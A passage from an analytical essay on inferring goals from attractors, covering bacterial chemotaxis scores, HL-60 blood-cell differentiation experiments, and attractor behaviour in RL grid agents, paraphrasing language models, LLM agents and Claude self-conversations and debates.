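Requiring the Lyapunov function to decrease only on average makes the test usable on real organisms, but it is no better at identifying goal-directed behavior than requiring strict decrease. For example, a checkout queue gets shorter on average if the cashier serves customers faster than they arrive, but no one would call the queue goal-directed.

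### How missing bacteria raise the score

In the walker model, the average path is 25 times the starting distance, so plasticity based on average path lengths would be 1/25, or 0.04, the same value as persistence. The bacteria's measured plasticity was more than ten times this value.

The most likely explanation is that the analysis included only bacteria that reached the goal line while the camera was following them. Lee and McShea acknowledge that this favors short paths but see no reason why it should systematically bias the slope. A small calculation suggests that it does bias the slope. The calculation uses walkers with no bias, each followed for 20 moves, and includes only those that reach the goal.

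| Starting distance | Share that arrive | Median path of those that arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | 4 |
| 4 | 38% | 10 |
| 6 | 19% | 14 |
| 8 | 8% | 16 |
| 10 | 3% | 18 |

Lee and McShea specify a line through the origin. Here its slope is 2, so walkers with zero persistence get a plasticity of 0.5. The bacteria do have a bias, so their plasticity may still be real, but a score of 0.5 or 0.7 from recordings like these is weak evidence of it.

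This matters for one of Lee and McShea's main conclusions, that goal-directedness has at least two partly independent components. They take it as a sign of this that the bacteria had lower persistence than the person but higher plasticity. The conclusion may still be right. They also imagine one person who nearly always moves toward a goal but in tiny zigzags, and another who rarely thinks about the goal but makes great progress when they do. In such cases one measure can be high while the other is low, because persistence ignores the length of a move.

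Lee and McShea decline to rank the bacteria and the person, because the scores depend on the setting as much as on the organism. They note that a person in the bacteria's channel would be concerned about drowning. The scales also differ, because they measured the person's starting distance in a straight line but the path in grid steps. If the source is four units across and four units up, it is 5.7 units away but takes at least eight steps to reach, so even a perfect searcher would score only 0.71.

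### A goal chosen in advance

Someone has to choose a goal before either score can be calculated. Lee and McShea placed the goal lines themselves, the first one arbitrarily, and there is no evidence that crossing either line was a goal for the bacteria. Persistence would be 0.04 whether the goal was the chemical, food or the end of the channel. The bacteria couldn't metabolize this chemical, so if their goal was food, they were making the same mistake as the mouse that goes to a yellow block instead of white cheese.

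There is no score above which a system counts as goal-directed. Lee and McShea intend the measures only for systems that people already agree have goals. This restriction is necessary because a marble rolling straight to the bottom of a bowl would score 1 on both measures, well above the human subject. They also exclude moving goals and avoidance behavior, such as a rabbit fleeing a fox. The measures seem most useful for comparing similar organisms in one setting, or one organism under different conditions, for example when it is tired.

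### Two routes to a mature cell

Cells can also move through a state space defined by gene activity instead of physical location. *Reprogramming cell fates* (Huang, 2009) describes a cell's state as a list of numbers, one for the activity of each gene. The distance between two states can be measured as the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. With four genes, for example, the distance from (1, 4, 0, 2) to (1, 0, 4, 4) is 0 + 16 + 16 + 4 = 36. The biologist Stuart Kauffman proposed that the body's roughly 250 cell types are attractors in the corresponding space for the whole genome.

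In *Cell fates as high-dimensional attractor states of a complex gene regulatory network* (2005), Huang, Eichler and colleagues tested this proposal on HL-60 cells, a line of immature blood cells from a leukemia patient. These cells can develop into neutrophils, white blood cells that attack microbes. The team treated one batch with the solvent DMSO and another with ATRA, a relative of vitamin A. They measured the activity of about 12,600 genes at 12 times, from two hours to seven days after treatment, and followed the cells' paths through a space of 2,773 dimensions.

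The two paths moved apart and then came together. The team called this the first experimental evidence for a high-dimensional attractor that corresponds to a cell type.

The experiment shows that two paths converge, but two paths are very little evidence of a basin of attraction, and they give little information about how wide it is. According to Mar, in *Transcription profiling of human HL-60 Cells Stimulated by ATRA and DMSO*, the data came from 24 gene chips, 12 for each chemical, or one chip per measurement time.

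Mar and Quackenbush (2009), in *Decomposition of Gene Expression State Space Trajectories*, explain the convergence without an attractor. They suggest that each chemical has its own short-lived side effects and that both also switch on the same maturation program. The paths diverge while the side effects last and converge once they fade, starting after about two days in these data.

To test this, they fitted curves to the activity of 2,890 genes over time. For 1,428 "core" genes, a single curve described both treatments adequately. The other 1,462 "transient" genes needed a separate curve for each treatment. The core group included 13 of 16 genes with known roles in this kind of maturation. The transient group included nine of ten genes known to respond to one of the chemicals.

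Mar and Quackenbush admit that the method is somewhat circular, because they define core genes as the ones that behave alike under both treatments. The known genes provide a more independent check. But they also accept that the result doesn't rule out an attractor, since side effects would be expected to fade near one. Their main objection is that a large class of disturbances should lead to an attractor, whereas few make these cells mature. This doesn't follow, because a basin can be broad even if few disturbances lead into it from a neighboring attractor, and the size of one basin doesn't show how hard it is to leave another.

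### Taking the chemical away

A chemical that stays in the dish is a persistent disturbance, so cells in DMSO and cells in ATRA are, strictly speaking, two different systems. A better test for a basin of attraction is to remove the chemical and see which state the cells move to.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2009), in *Using cell fate attractors to uncover transcriptional regulation of HL60 neutrophil differentiation*, treated HL60 cells with 80 combinations of ATRA dose and duration and measured how many cells carried CD11b, an early marker of maturation. A high dose for five days and a dose 20 times lower for seven days each produced the marker in 54 percent of cells. The team then selected the cells with the marker from each of these two groups and grew them without ATRA for another five days. The high-dose cells came to look like neutrophils, while the low-dose cells went back to looking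 like untreated ones.

This is good evidence for two basins with a boundary between them. It also shows that a single measurement can reveal little about a cell's fate. Both groups had the same share of cells with the marker, just as V has the same value at 0.1 and −0.1 in the two-well system, but the groups had different fates.

*Multistable and multistep dynamics in neutrophil differentiation* reports a further sign of two attractors. HL-60 cells received a range of DMSO doses for a week. The cells that had received the highest dose were then washed and given the same range again. At a given dose, the share of cells with a high level of the marker depended on their earlier treatment. The two-well system behaves this way under a moderate steady push, because both wells still exist and the system stays in the one where it started.

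The same study found that cells previously exposed to DMSO responded faster to a second dose, but gradually lost this advantage after more than four days without the chemical.

### How similar are the mature cells?

Later work casts doubt on the claim that DMSO and ATRA lead to the same state. Ghonyan, Poghosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling the functional landscape of ATRA- and DMSO-differentiated HL-60 cells*, compared cells after five days of either treatment. Both kinds resembled immature neutrophils. The ATRA cells were more mature, but the DMSO cells stuck to surfaces and migrated better.

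*An optimized method to differentiate HL60 cells into neutrophil-like cells* (Collie, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off. ATRA tended to give more cells the lobed nuclei typical of neutrophils than DMSO did, but the ATRA-treated cells migrated poorly toward a chemical signal, while the DMSO-treated cells migrated well. One day of ATRA followed by four days of DMSO produced cells that had lobed nuclei and migrated well.

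So the paths converge only approximately. The remaining differences may shrink with time, or the chemicals may hold the cells at slightly different resting points, as a constant force does in the two-well system. There may also be several neighboring attractors. Waiting longer would help to decide between these explanations, but the cells eventually die, and death is also a state they never leave. Ghonyan and colleagues saw significantly more dead cells by the sixth day of either treatment.

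### Whose goal would it be?

Together, the experiments make it fairly likely that the immature and mature states are both attractors, at least over several days. I expect most biologists would accept this without concluding that the cells have goals.

 

Huang's explanation in *Reprogramming cell fates* is based only on how genes regulate one another. If one gene suppresses another, a state in which both are highly active can't last. Constraints like this leave only a few combinations of gene activity stable, much as the shape of a bowl determines where a marble comes to rest.

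The convergence of the two routes also has a simple explanation. Mar and Quackenbush describe how DMSO raises the level of the protein p27, while ATRA raises the level of p21. Both proteins block the same enzyme complex, which the cell needs to keep dividing. Two routes can lead to the same state without goal-directed behavior, as when either of two switches turns off a lamp.

Blocking a route would give stronger evidence for a goal. If researchers disabled p21 in cells treated with ATRA and the cells still matured by some other means, the cells would be getting around an obstacle, which a marble can't do. The 2005 experiment didn't test this, because the researchers supplied both routes themselves.

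The answer to Bedau's question about who benefits depends on the setting. In a healthy body, neutrophils protect the organism from infection, so their maturation could serve one of the organism's goals. Leukemia cells that mature stop dividing and soon die, which is why doctors give ATRA to some leukemia patients. In that case, the patient benefits from the cells' maturation.

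## Attractors in trained AI systems

The designers of an AI system know what they trained it or asked it to do, so they can compare that with where its behavior ends up. Researchers can't make the same comparison for a bacterium or a blood cell, because nobody can look up its goal.

### A policy small enough to map completely

Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, trained agents to walk to any chosen square of a grid. The main grid is 8 by 8. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into the edge leaves it where it is. It has 16 moves to reach the goal and receives a reward of 1 only if it succeeds.

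A small neural network took the coordinates of a square and of the goal and estimated the reward the agent could expect from that square. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, gradually improved these estimates. During training, the agent sometimes moved at random to explore. After training, Dash turned off the random moves, so the agent always moved to the available square with the highest estimate.

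For a given goal, each square then has exactly one successor. There are only 64 squares, so a path must revisit one within 64 moves, and from then on it repeats. A computer can therefore follow the path from every square and list every attractor and its basin exactly. Some paths end at the goal, while others end in a loop or at a wrong square where the agent keeps walking into a wall.

Dash compared five settings, each with 20 training runs of 500 episodes. The standard setting used temporal-difference learning, which corrects the estimate for one square using the estimate for the next. A second used Monte Carlo learning, which waits until the episode ends and uses its final result. The other three kept the standard method but trained more often on goals at the edge, enlarged the grid to 12 by 12, or added walls with a narrow passage. The following shares of squares are averages of Dash's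 figures over all runs and goals. Two rows add up to 99 percent because of rounding.

| Setting | Lead to the goal | Lead to the largest wrong attractor | Lead to other wrong attractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44% | 47% | 9% |
| More edge goals | 46% | 49% | 5% |
| Monte Carlo learning | 19% | 48% | 32% |
| Walls and a passage | 32% | 39% | 28% |
| 12 by 12 grid | 19% | 56% | 25% |

Dash defines separate measures for wrong squares and for loops but doesn't report how the failures divide between them.

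The agents trained for only 500 episodes, which can cover at most an eighth of the 4,032 combinations of start and goal on the 8 by 8 grid, so we can infer little about well-trained agents from these failure rates. The random seed also had a large effect. In the standard setting, otherwise identical runs reached the goal from between 26 and 67 percent of starts. Success during training was a poor predictor of which runs would do better. The best run had succeeded in 39 percent of its training episodes, and one of the two worst in 41 percent.

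### How a failure passes the attractor test

The agent's estimates give a function that never increases, even when the agent fails. Every real move on the grid can be undone, so after one move the agent has the option of going back to the previous square. Since it picks the option with the highest estimate, the square it reaches after two moves never has a lower estimate than the square it started from. The sum of the estimates for the current square and the next one therefore can't fall before the agent reaches the goal, so minus the sum can't rise.

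For example, suppose the agent passes through squares with estimates of 0.50, 0.62 and 0.55, then keeps alternating between the last two. The sum rises from 1.12 to 1.17 and stays there. Unless two squares have exactly equal estimates, the sum keeps rising until the agent either stops against a wall or alternates between two neighboring squares. Every wrong attractor should therefore be one of these two kinds.

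A wrong attractor of this kind can have a broad basin and a Lyapunov function that decreases throughout it, and the agent returns to it after a push. An observer who took the attractor with the largest basin to be the goal would often mistake a failure for the goal. In 51 percent of cases in the standard setting, a single wrong attractor captured at least half of all squares and more than the goal did. Across all five settings, the figure was 54 percent (4,196 of 7,760 cases).

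Even a successful agent's attractor depends partly on the rules of the experiment. The agent has no move for standing still, so it can't stay on a goal in the middle of the grid. Dash treats the goal as a state the agent never leaves, which makes sense because the episode ends there. If the episode continued, the agent would step off the goal and often step straight back. An observer would see it alternating between two squares and couldn't tell which was the goal.

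The best predictor of failure is *local goal support*, which Dash defines as the share of neighboring squares from which the agent steps onto the goal. If it is zero, no path from elsewhere can reach the goal, because every path has to enter through a neighboring square. Dash predicted failure whenever support was at most one half, and counted a goal as failed if the agent reached it from fewer than a quarter of the starting positions. In the standard setting, 92 percent of the predicted failures were real, and the rule predicted 93 percent of all failures.

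However, strong local support doesn't guarantee success. In 34 cases in the standard setting, all four neighbors led to the goal but fewer than three quarters of starts did, with an average of 59 percent. Testing only small pushes would miss these failures, as in the model of the Amazon forest.

An observer could learn more by changing the goal coordinates given to the network. In one run, the agent reached the goal at (3, 4) from every starting position. When the goal was (4, 3), one diagonal step away, the agent got stuck in a loop in the upper part of the grid from most starting positions, and when it was (7, 3), the agent never reached it. If a wrong attractor stayed in the same place for every goal, the agent would have a fixed preference for that place. If the attractor moved or disappeared, a better explanation would be an error in the estimates for one particular goal.

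### Paraphrases that alternate

A language model has far too many states to list, and its replies are partly random, so researchers can only sample them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, treated a text as the state and one round of paraphrasing as the step to the next state. They took 1,000 English sentences and had eight models paraphrase their own output for 15 rounds. In each round they generated ten candidates and kept the one the model gave the highest probability.

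The texts soon began to alternate. In one example, GPT-4o mini described the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, as a "safeguard" in round 7, a "protection" in round 8 and a "safeguard" again in round 9. The team measured how similar each text was to the one two rounds earlier, on a scale where 1 means identical. GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86, while Llama3-70B had a weaker cycle and scored 0.60. A text that never changed would also score 1, so the score alone doesn't prove a cycle. Texts from even-numbered rounds also resembled one another more than they resembled texts from odd-numbered rounds, which is stronger evidence.

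Wang and colleagues explain the cycles by self-reinforcement. The model favors certain phrasings and becomes more confident in them with each round. They add that paraphrasing is reversible, since any text is a paraphrase of its own paraphrase. They found similar cycles when the models polished or clarified a text, and when they translated it back and forth. (The translation result is less surprising, because that procedure returns to the original language every second round.)

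A very simple model with no goal would behave in the same way. Suppose it ranks all the paraphrases of a sentence in a fixed order and always outputs the highest-ranked one that differs from its input. From almost any start, it outputs its first choice, A. From A it goes to its second choice, B, and from B it returns to A. If it also has to avoid the text before its input, it cycles through A, B and C. When Wang and colleagues told the model they tested to avoid both of the last two texts, its cycle also lengthened to three.

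The length of the cycle seems to come from the experimental loop, and the texts in it from the model's output distribution, the probabilities it gives to possible replies. The tendencies in this distribution are partly shared across prompts and models, since the cycle persisted when the team switched at random between four prompts and when they alternated between four models. The cycle seems unlikely to be a goal, because someone who asks for one paraphrase after another presumably wants new wording.

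The team also applied a persistent disturbance by editing 5 percent of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62. Some of this drop comes from the edits themselves, which make the texts differ each round. A single edit followed by several undisturbed rounds would test more cleanly whether the model returns to the same two texts. Changing what the prompt forbids is more informative about the cause, because it changed the attractor just as the loop explanation predicts.

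### An estimated potential for language-model agents

In *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for a decreasing function more directly, by estimating one from the transitions between an agent's states. In their simplest task, a state is a word whose letters add up to 100, counting from A as 1 to Z as 26. The model receives one such word and has to produce another.

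Their function V, which they call a potential, is lower for states that the agent prefers. They choose V to make the total penalty for transitions as small as possible, with a penalty that is large when a transition raises V and small when it lowers V. If every possible transition lowers V or leaves it unchanged, they call V a Lyapunov function. Real agents don't meet that condition, so the team tested a weaker one called detailed balance. It says that for any two states f and g,

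ln(P(f to g) / P(g to f)) = V(f) − V(g)

where P is the probability of the transition and V is in suitable units. In the long run, changes from f to g are then exactly as common as changes from g to f. Detailed balance rules out any loop with a preferred direction, like the one in rock-paper-scissors, but it allows two states to alternate.

The second main agent proposes formulas to fit a dataset, and its states are the formulas. It used several language models, which made 50,228 transitions between 7,484 formulas. Song and colleagues compared the two sides of the equation for pairs of states with observed transitions in both directions. For calibration, they repeated the analysis on shuffled data and on simulated data that obeyed detailed balance exactly.

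| Task | Pairs of states | Correlation, shuffled data | Correlation, real data | Correlation, exact detailed balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting formulas | 1,317 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Words that add up to 100 (GPT-5 Nano) | 329 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words starting with S | 240 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Meaningless strings of numbers (GPT-5 Nano) | 455 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.86 |

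Detailed balance is therefore a fair approximation for some tasks and a rough one for others. The comparison also leaves out many pairs, including 27,740 in the formula and word tasks that the team saw change in one direction only, mostly just once. Most of these satisfied an inequality that the team checked instead, but this is a weaker test.

Song and colleagues interpret V as a measure of "how far the LLM perceives it to be from the goal", and suggest that language models implicitly learn such functions instead of sets of rules. A plainer interpretation is that V reflects how often the agent visits a state. When detailed balance holds, V equals minus the logarithm of the long-run share of time the agent spends in a state, plus a constant. This is Friston and Ao's definition of value with the sign reversed. The team confirmed the connection for GPT-5 Nano's words. After averaging over groups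 of words, V estimated from long-run frequencies had a correlation of 0.97 with their own V. A word has a low V because the model often ends up at it, which could be due to a goal or a habit.

The word task favors habitual answers because every valid word satisfies the condition equally well. In 20,000 attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only five different valid words. When it started from a word other than "attitude", it answered "attitude" 91 percent of the time. Motivational writers often point out that the letters of "attitude" add up to 100, so the training text probably contains this answer. When the model started from "attitude", it failed in 98 percent of attempts, either giving an invalid word or repeating "attitude". An agent that aimed to keep producing new valid words would avoid this attractor.

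In the formula task, success can be measured independently of V, by how closely a formula fits the data. The team searched for an explicit expression for V and found one with 49 parameters, based on features such as a formula's complexity. V fell in 69.6 percent of the 9,769 transitions with a probability above 5 percent, rose in 25.8 percent and stayed the same in the rest. Formulas with a low V did not necessarily fit the data better. An observer who inferred the agent's goal from V would therefore conclude that it was looking for formulas of a certain form, although its task was to find formulas that fit the data.

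The 69.6 percent figure also counts each kind of transition once, however often it happens. In a settled system with detailed balance, every transition is as common as its reverse, so V rises as often as it falls. Under detailed balance, V therefore trends in one direction only while the agent is still settling.

Changing the task would help to distinguish goal pursuit from habit. The experimenters could ask for words that add up to 99 and see whether "attitude" still appears, or give the formula agent different data. If V ranked the formulas in the same order for both datasets, it would be measuring a habit, but if the ranking shifted toward formulas that fit the new data, the agent would be responding to its task.

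### Two instances of Claude

Anthropic reported the best-known attractor in a language model in May 2025, in the system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Researchers connected two instances of Claude Opus 4 and gave them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 percent of conversations, they soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or empty messages. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 conversations that Anthropic analyzed, an average of about 96 times each.

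Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and says it emerged without intentional training for it. Kyle Fish, who set up the experiments, recalled in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that basically all the conversations followed the same route, though they differed in flavor and exact endpoint.

The state here is the whole conversation so far, because each reply depends on all of it. That state never repeats, since the conversation only gets longer. The attractor exists only in a coarser description, such as the topic or tone, which someone has to choose. Repeated paraphrasing of a single text avoids this problem, because each round depends only on the current text.

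The size of the basin depends on how conversations start. Anthropic also ran automated audits that gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13 percent of these conversations reached the same state within 50 turns. In one, an auditor tried to get Claude to plan a criminal network, and Claude ended with short lines about emptiness and a gateless gate. So Claude can reach the attractor without talking freely to another copy of itself, but it does so much less often when it has a task or role.

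In the most informative experiment, the instances could end the conversation at any time, and they did so after about 7 turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and expressed gratitude, but they typically stopped before the spiritual part. This is evidence against the idea that they were aiming for bliss, since an agent with that aim would have a reason to stay. It isn't conclusive, because an instance at turn 7 might not foresee where the conversation would go.

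Scott Alexander's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (Astral Codex Ten) compares the phenomenon to repeatedly copying an image with AI until it becomes a caricature. On this account, each instance slightly amplifies its partner's tendencies. If every reply made a tendency 10 percent stronger, it would roughly double in 7 turns and grow 17-fold in 30. Such growth would explain how a mild tendency could lead to an extreme ending in a long conversation while short conversations look ordinary.

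Later models end up in different states. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a similar experiment on several generations of Claude, with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model.

| Model | A common ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
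| Claude Mythos Preview | Circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

The bliss ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward. The loop was the same for every model, so the differences between the endings must come from the models. In all the endings the conversation decays into repetition, probably less because of the models than because the loop requires another reply when there is nothing left to say.

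Anthropic describes "a lack of directedness in the absence of an external objective". In some conversations, the two instances began by inventing a small task but dropped it within a few turns. The company is unsure whether to regard the differences between models as personalities or as trained habits of style.

For Mythos Preview, inferring the goal from the attractor would give almost the opposite of what the instances appeared to be doing. In one conversation, they wrote a sonnet together, said goodbye, and then kept exchanging emoji and further goodbyes. The attractor is a conversation that doesn't end, but the instances appeared to be trying to end it. Giving them a way to leave would help show whether they were trying to continue the conversation or were stuck in it. If they left as soon as they started saying goodbye, the circular talk would be a product of the loop, as with the agent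 in the grid that keeps walking into a wall.

### Changing the partner

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) studied 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They first had each model debate a copy of itself, then paired different models so that the new partner would act as a persistent disturbance to the conversation. An embedding program turned each reply into a list of 384 numbers, with similar replies getting similar lists, and they subtracted the topic's average from each list.

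They report that each model on its own ended in a characteristic region. To measure separation, they take the average squared distance from a model's final replies to those of the nearest other model and divide it by the spread of the model's own final replies. The results ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, and they take any value above 1 as a sign of separate regions. This threshold can't show separation, because the average squared distance between two groups equals the squared distance between their centers plus the spread of each group. The measure is therefore always above 1, and it would be 2 for two models whose replies had the same distribution.

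Their other checks are more convincing. Paths that began close together moved apart as the debates went on. The same pattern appeared when they replaced the supporter and opponent roles with a neutral one, so it doesn't depend on those roles. When they repeated some debates with three random seeds, the models returned to similar regions.

When two different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 24 percent closer together than when each debated itself. The figure was 68 percent for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano, while the replies of Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash were no closer. Ko and Geiping also measured how far each model moved along the line toward its partner's usual ending, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (all the way). Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, at 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67.

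These last scores probably overstate the partner's influence. Each one starts from one reply the model gave in a debate with a copy of itself, and that reply is partly random. A fresh reply from the same model would tend not to share its quirks, so it would usually land further along the line even if the partner had no effect. The fall in the distance between the two models doesn't have this bias.

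Claude Haiku's resistance could look like persistence toward a goal, but its partners mainly picked up a way of talking from it. Another language model rated the replies and found that Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did, and that its partners did so more than usual when they talked to it. A strong habit would explain this as well as a goal would. To tell whether it has a habit or a goal, an experimenter could give Claude Haiku a task that such comments would spoil and see whether it stopped making them.

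Each model in the debates also had an assigned aim, to support or oppose a statement. Ko and Geiping asked the models for their own position after every turn. Grok held to strong support. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift toward neutral positions whichever side they were assigned, and in some debates a GPT model told to oppose the statement became more supportive of it. An observer who inferred the GPT model's instructions from its final position in those debates would wrongly conclude that it had been told to support the statement.
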